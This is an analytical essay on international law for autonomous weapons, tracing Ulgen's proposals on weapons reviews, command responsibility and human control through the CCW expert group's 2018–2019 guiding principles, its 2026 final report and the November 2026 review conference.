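The main objection to international oversight is that states keep their weapons reviews secret for military reasons. A thorough review of an autonomous weapon would record how often it misidentifies targets, when its sensors fail and what its software looks for. An enemy who obtained the review could learn how to hide from the weapon or deceive it. Officials might also write less candidly if they expected foreigners to read their reviews, which would weaken the safeguard Ulgen wants to strengthen.

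States can disclose how they review weapons without disclosing what they find. Australia gave the Group a working paper on its own review process, and Britain has said publicly who conducts its reviews. An international body could ask each state whether its reviews cover platforms and which modifications lead to a new review, without seeing any test results. That would expose the gap Ulgen describes, though it would not catch a state that followed a sound procedure and still approved an unlawful weapon.

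Outsiders could catch that only with access to at least some of the findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, because its inspectors enter military and industrial sites under rules that protect confidential information. But states accepted those inspections to enforce a ban, and they have much less reason to accept similar inspections for weapons they intend to keep.

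## August 2018 and after: command responsibility and what the Group agreed

Ulgen's 2019 article cites the August report for one sentence, which presents command responsibility as an example of "human agency" in the law of war, meaning that people make the decisions and answer for them. Ulgen then outlines the doctrine and, in the conclusion, proposes extending it to the people who design and build weapons. The August report presumably covered the doctrine in more detail, but Ulgen does not cite the report for this proposal, so the idea may have been added later.

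### The elements of command responsibility

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior who neither committed nor ordered a crime. According to Ulgen, the accused must be a military commander or civilian superior of the person who committed the crime. The superior must have known, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was committing the crime or was about to, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

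The doctrine assumes that both the superior and the subordinate are human. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to make sure their forces know the law and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings against those who break it. A commander can do neither with a machine. A machine also cannot commit a war crime, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind. If a weapon selects the wrong target by itself, the superior may have no subordinate's crime to answer for.

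Ulgen regards commanders as direct participants in hostilities even if they never fire a weapon, because they decide on the attack, choose the means and give the orders. A commander who orders the use of a weapon knowing that it cannot "predictably and reliably" tell civilians from combatants therefore fails in the duty to prevent breaches. Ulgen also proposes counting designers, engineers, programmers and manufacturers as subordinates if their task is to create or maintain a new weapons system. This proposal seems aimed at cases where the commander does not know about the weapon's fault because it is in software that someone else wrote.

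### A strike after a software update

Suppose an army has a drone that finds and attacks military lorries without further instructions. An engineer at the manufacturer releases new recognition software to meet a deadline, despite having seen tests in which it sometimes mistook buses for lorries. The engineer's manager has seen the same tests and does nothing. An army commander who knows only that the software is new orders an operator to launch the drone, and it destroys a bus full of civilians.

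The operator has no subordinates, so command responsibility does not apply. The operator also expected the drone to attack lorries and probably committed no crime.

The commander is the operator's superior and could have grounded the drone. But the operator committed no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Counting the engineer as a subordinate too changes little, because the commander had not heard about the tests. A prosecutor might argue that the commander should have asked for them. That argument would be stronger at the International Criminal Court, whose statute covers military commanders who "should have known".

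The engineer supervises nobody and could be guilty only of a personal crime. Releasing faulty software to meet a deadline is careless and perhaps reckless. Negligence is not generally enough for a war crime, and international courts have disagreed on whether recklessness is enough.

The manager comes closest to meeting the elements of command responsibility, as a superior who knew about the tests and could have withdrawn the update. But the manager is liable only if the engineer's act was itself a crime. Ulgen's extension would add a subordinate, but there would still be no underlying crime.

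The result changes if the army traces the strike to the update and the commander keeps ordering flights over roads that buses use. An operator who launches the drone knowing this may be guilty of an indiscriminate attack. The commander would then meet all three elements of command responsibility and might also be guilty of ordering the attack. Command responsibility is therefore most useful after a first accident, once people in the chain of command know of a risk they cannot ignore.

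### Effective control over civilian engineers

Ulgen's proposal also has to satisfy the requirement of effective control. In *Delalić*, a 1998 judgment that Ulgen cites for the elements of the doctrine, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that superiors must have the material ability to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A battalion commander cannot dismiss or discipline a programmer at a private company and may not know who wrote the code. The tribunal's appeals chamber also held in 2003 that a commander is not responsible for crimes subordinates committed before he or she took command, and an engineer may have finished work on a weapon years before the commander's posting.

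Part of the answer is in Article 87(1), which covers "other persons under their control" as well as members of the armed forces. This could include a contractor who maintains the software at a base and takes instructions from the commander. For engineers elsewhere, the obvious superior is a company manager or a defence official. Ulgen includes civilian superiors in the doctrine and cites the trial of Friedrich Flick, a German industrialist. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Flick in 1947, partly over forced labour that Flick's deputy had obtained with Flick's knowledge and approval. Ulgen does not say which superior would answer for the engineers. The proposal is fairly convincing if it means their managers, but much less so if it means officers in the field.

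Delegates took up the same problem in August 2018. The United Nations report of that year's sessions records a question about holding developers accountable, and a view that individuals could be accountable "at all stages of weapons development and deployment". This kind of accountability does not require a subordinate, because a court can try engineers for their own crimes. Prosecutors would still have to prove a crime, which they could not do in the case of the bus.

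### Ulgen's account of human control

In the 2019 article, Ulgen argues that human control requires the "actual and effective exercise of judgment and reasoning" before and during deployment. Before deployment, officials, legal advisers, designers and programmers decide whether to develop a weapon and whether it can comply with the law. During deployment, commanders and operators choose the weapon and apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Someone who only operates an on/off switch to trigger an attack has made none of these judgements, so Ulgen does not consider this adequate control.

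Ulgen does not specify how much judgement each attack needs. This matters for weapons like the anti-tank artillery weapon that delegates discussed in 2018, whose user selects only the target area. Each warhead releases two munitions, which scan an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attack if they detect a target and otherwise self-destruct. Nobody can stop the munitions after release, yet the weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. A user who first checks that the area contains no civilian vehicles has exercised real judgement. But the weapon still seems to fail Ulgen's separate requirement that humans be able to deactivate any weapon, although an ordinary shell in flight would fail it too.

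States had several names for the human role. Ulgen's footnotes list who used which term, mostly in the debates of November 2017.

| Term | States and groups Ulgen lists |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, New Zealand, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Human control | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, China, Croatia, Estonia, European Union, Germany, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, Non-Aligned Movement, Pakistan, Peru, Poland, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
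| Human judgment | Estonia, Ireland, Israel (2016), Netherlands, Norway, United States, Zambia |
| Human involvement | Austria, China |
| Human supervision | Belgium, United States |

Eight states appear in more than one row, which supports Ulgen's remark that delegations used the terms interchangeably. The footnotes do not show whether a speaker supported a term or criticised it, so Russia's place in the first row is only weak evidence that it supported that term.

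The choice of term can still affect what a state has to do. A government can satisfy a requirement of "judgment" by pointing to the officer who decided to launch the weapon, but "control" suggests some power over the weapon after launch. Ulgen wants both judgment and control. Gill, the Group's chair, responded to the disagreement with a list of four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which delegates could in theory combine into 192 phrases such as "ensuring sufficient human supervision".

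### The guiding principles of 2018 and 2019

In August 2018 the Group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" rather than choosing one of the listed phrases. One principle is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons throughout a weapon's life cycle, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control". A third repeats the review duty in Article 36 almost word for word, but only "in accordance with States' obligations", so it does not by itself bind a state that has no such duty.

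The 2018 report covers human-machine interaction separately from the principles. It identifies six points at which people affect a weapon, from political direction before development to assessment after use. It also calls for a legal review of any modification that "significantly changes the use" of an existing weapon. Ulgen's proposal for repeated reviews has no such threshold, but the report's may not be a good one. The update in the example above made the drone less accurate without changing its use, so it might not have been reviewed.

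In 2019 the Group added an eleventh principle: human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. This interaction may take different forms at different stages of the weapon's life, and how much is necessary depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven principles that November. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* points to the 2019 reports of both meetings for the full text.

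The principles match Ulgen's view that people must remain responsible from development to use. They do not extend the meaning of "subordinate" or provide for international oversight of weapons reviews, and they leave open whether an on/off switch would be enough.

### The claim that Ulgen's work was "instrumental"

The University of Nottingham says that Ulgen's work "has been instrumental in influencing" the Group, "culminating in the adoption of the 2019 Guiding Principles". Some influence is possible given the dates, since the April report was available more than four months before the Group agreed on the first ten principles. The August report was available for only a few days before then.

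But much of the content is older than either report. The Group's conclusions of November 2017 and the Franco-German and Dutch-Swiss papers of that year already covered existing law, state responsibility and weapons reviews. In her article, Ulgen describes a general consensus among states in 2017 that people must keep their role in applying the law.

The wording of the principles shows no sign of Ulgen's influence either. They do not use "human agency", the central term of the 2019 article. The phrase "human-machine interaction" was already in the Group's 2018 agenda, and France and the United States used it in the titles of their August working papers.

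Only the chair or a delegation could independently confirm the claim that Ulgen was "instrumental", and the Nottingham page cites neither. The page also calls Ulgen "Academic Legal Expert" to the Group, a title that does not appear in the Group's 2018 report. Ulgen may well have helped some delegates think through these questions, but the evidence does not support the claim that Ulgen was instrumental.

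### The final report of September 2026

The principles did not settle how to define lethal autonomous weapons or what legal form any new rules would take. In 2023 the parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired thirty days of meetings on this between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft known as the rolling text. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption of the final report to 4 September 2026, but the campaign group Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day, after In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock".

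The UN Group of Governmental Experts now had an agreed characterisation of LAWS. Its draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The ICRC (2026) called the July draft's version "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

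According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained shortly before the text's adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of doing", not on the purpose of its design. It covers a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack set only a category of target and the system decides which objects in that category to attack, but not if those people have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

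This is narrower than Ulgen's 2018 definition, which included armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 text, a drone that can attack only targets its crew has selected is not a LAWS, but one with an automatic mode for selecting and attacking targets apparently is, even if its crew normally fly it by hand. Including such drones brings the text somewhat closer to Ulgen's broader approach. Ulgen's description also included the use of AI, which the December draft did not require.

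In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict and specifies how people exercise them. The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* garbles the phrase, but Türkiye's statement before the adoption has the same words. The draft in March had proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The final wording is close to Ulgen's position because it treats judgement as part of what the law requires.

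Türkiye said that these references set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. Ulgen could probably accept both statements, because in the 2019 article Ulgen also derives human control from existing law and asks for judgement at particular stages, not constant supervision. Russia started from a similar premise, telling the preparatory meeting that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but concluded that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. Ulgen's article does not allow states that discretion, at least where it would reduce control to a switch.

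Late changes removed several provisions that Ulgen's account would support. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a closed meeting on the last day, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers outside. According to Tan, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, had negotiators delete requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. Human Rights Watch says that the final text also no longer refers to design and development, ethics, explainability or traceability.

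Ulgen treats design and development as the first stage of control and places checking a target before a strike in the second. The loss of predictability and reliability also makes it harder to hold commanders responsible. If nobody has to establish whether a weapon can distinguish civilians, commanders are less likely to know that it cannot. In den Bosch said the report did keep measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

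The sections on accountability and legal reviews seem to have changed little since 2018. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement on the March draft, welcomed the rule that responsibility cannot pass to machines and discussed the phrase "chain of human command and control", both of which were in the 2018 principles. Türkiye understood the final report to leave legal reviews to each state under its own obligations, with no duty to share source code or training data. If other states read it the same way, the self-regulation that Ulgen criticised will continue.

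### The review conference of November 2026

Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 76 states supported negotiating a legally binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of the 128 parties that Ziegler (2026) counts in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. These states wanted more than Ulgen had asked for in 2019. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining issues.

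The review conference met in Geneva in the third week of November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the decisive text changed in its last days. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement in a UN draft. Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

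States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, thinks the consensus requirement gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more neutral but also reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. The instrument could still include the international check on weapons reviews that Ulgen wanted, but only if every government that prefers to review its own weapons agreed.
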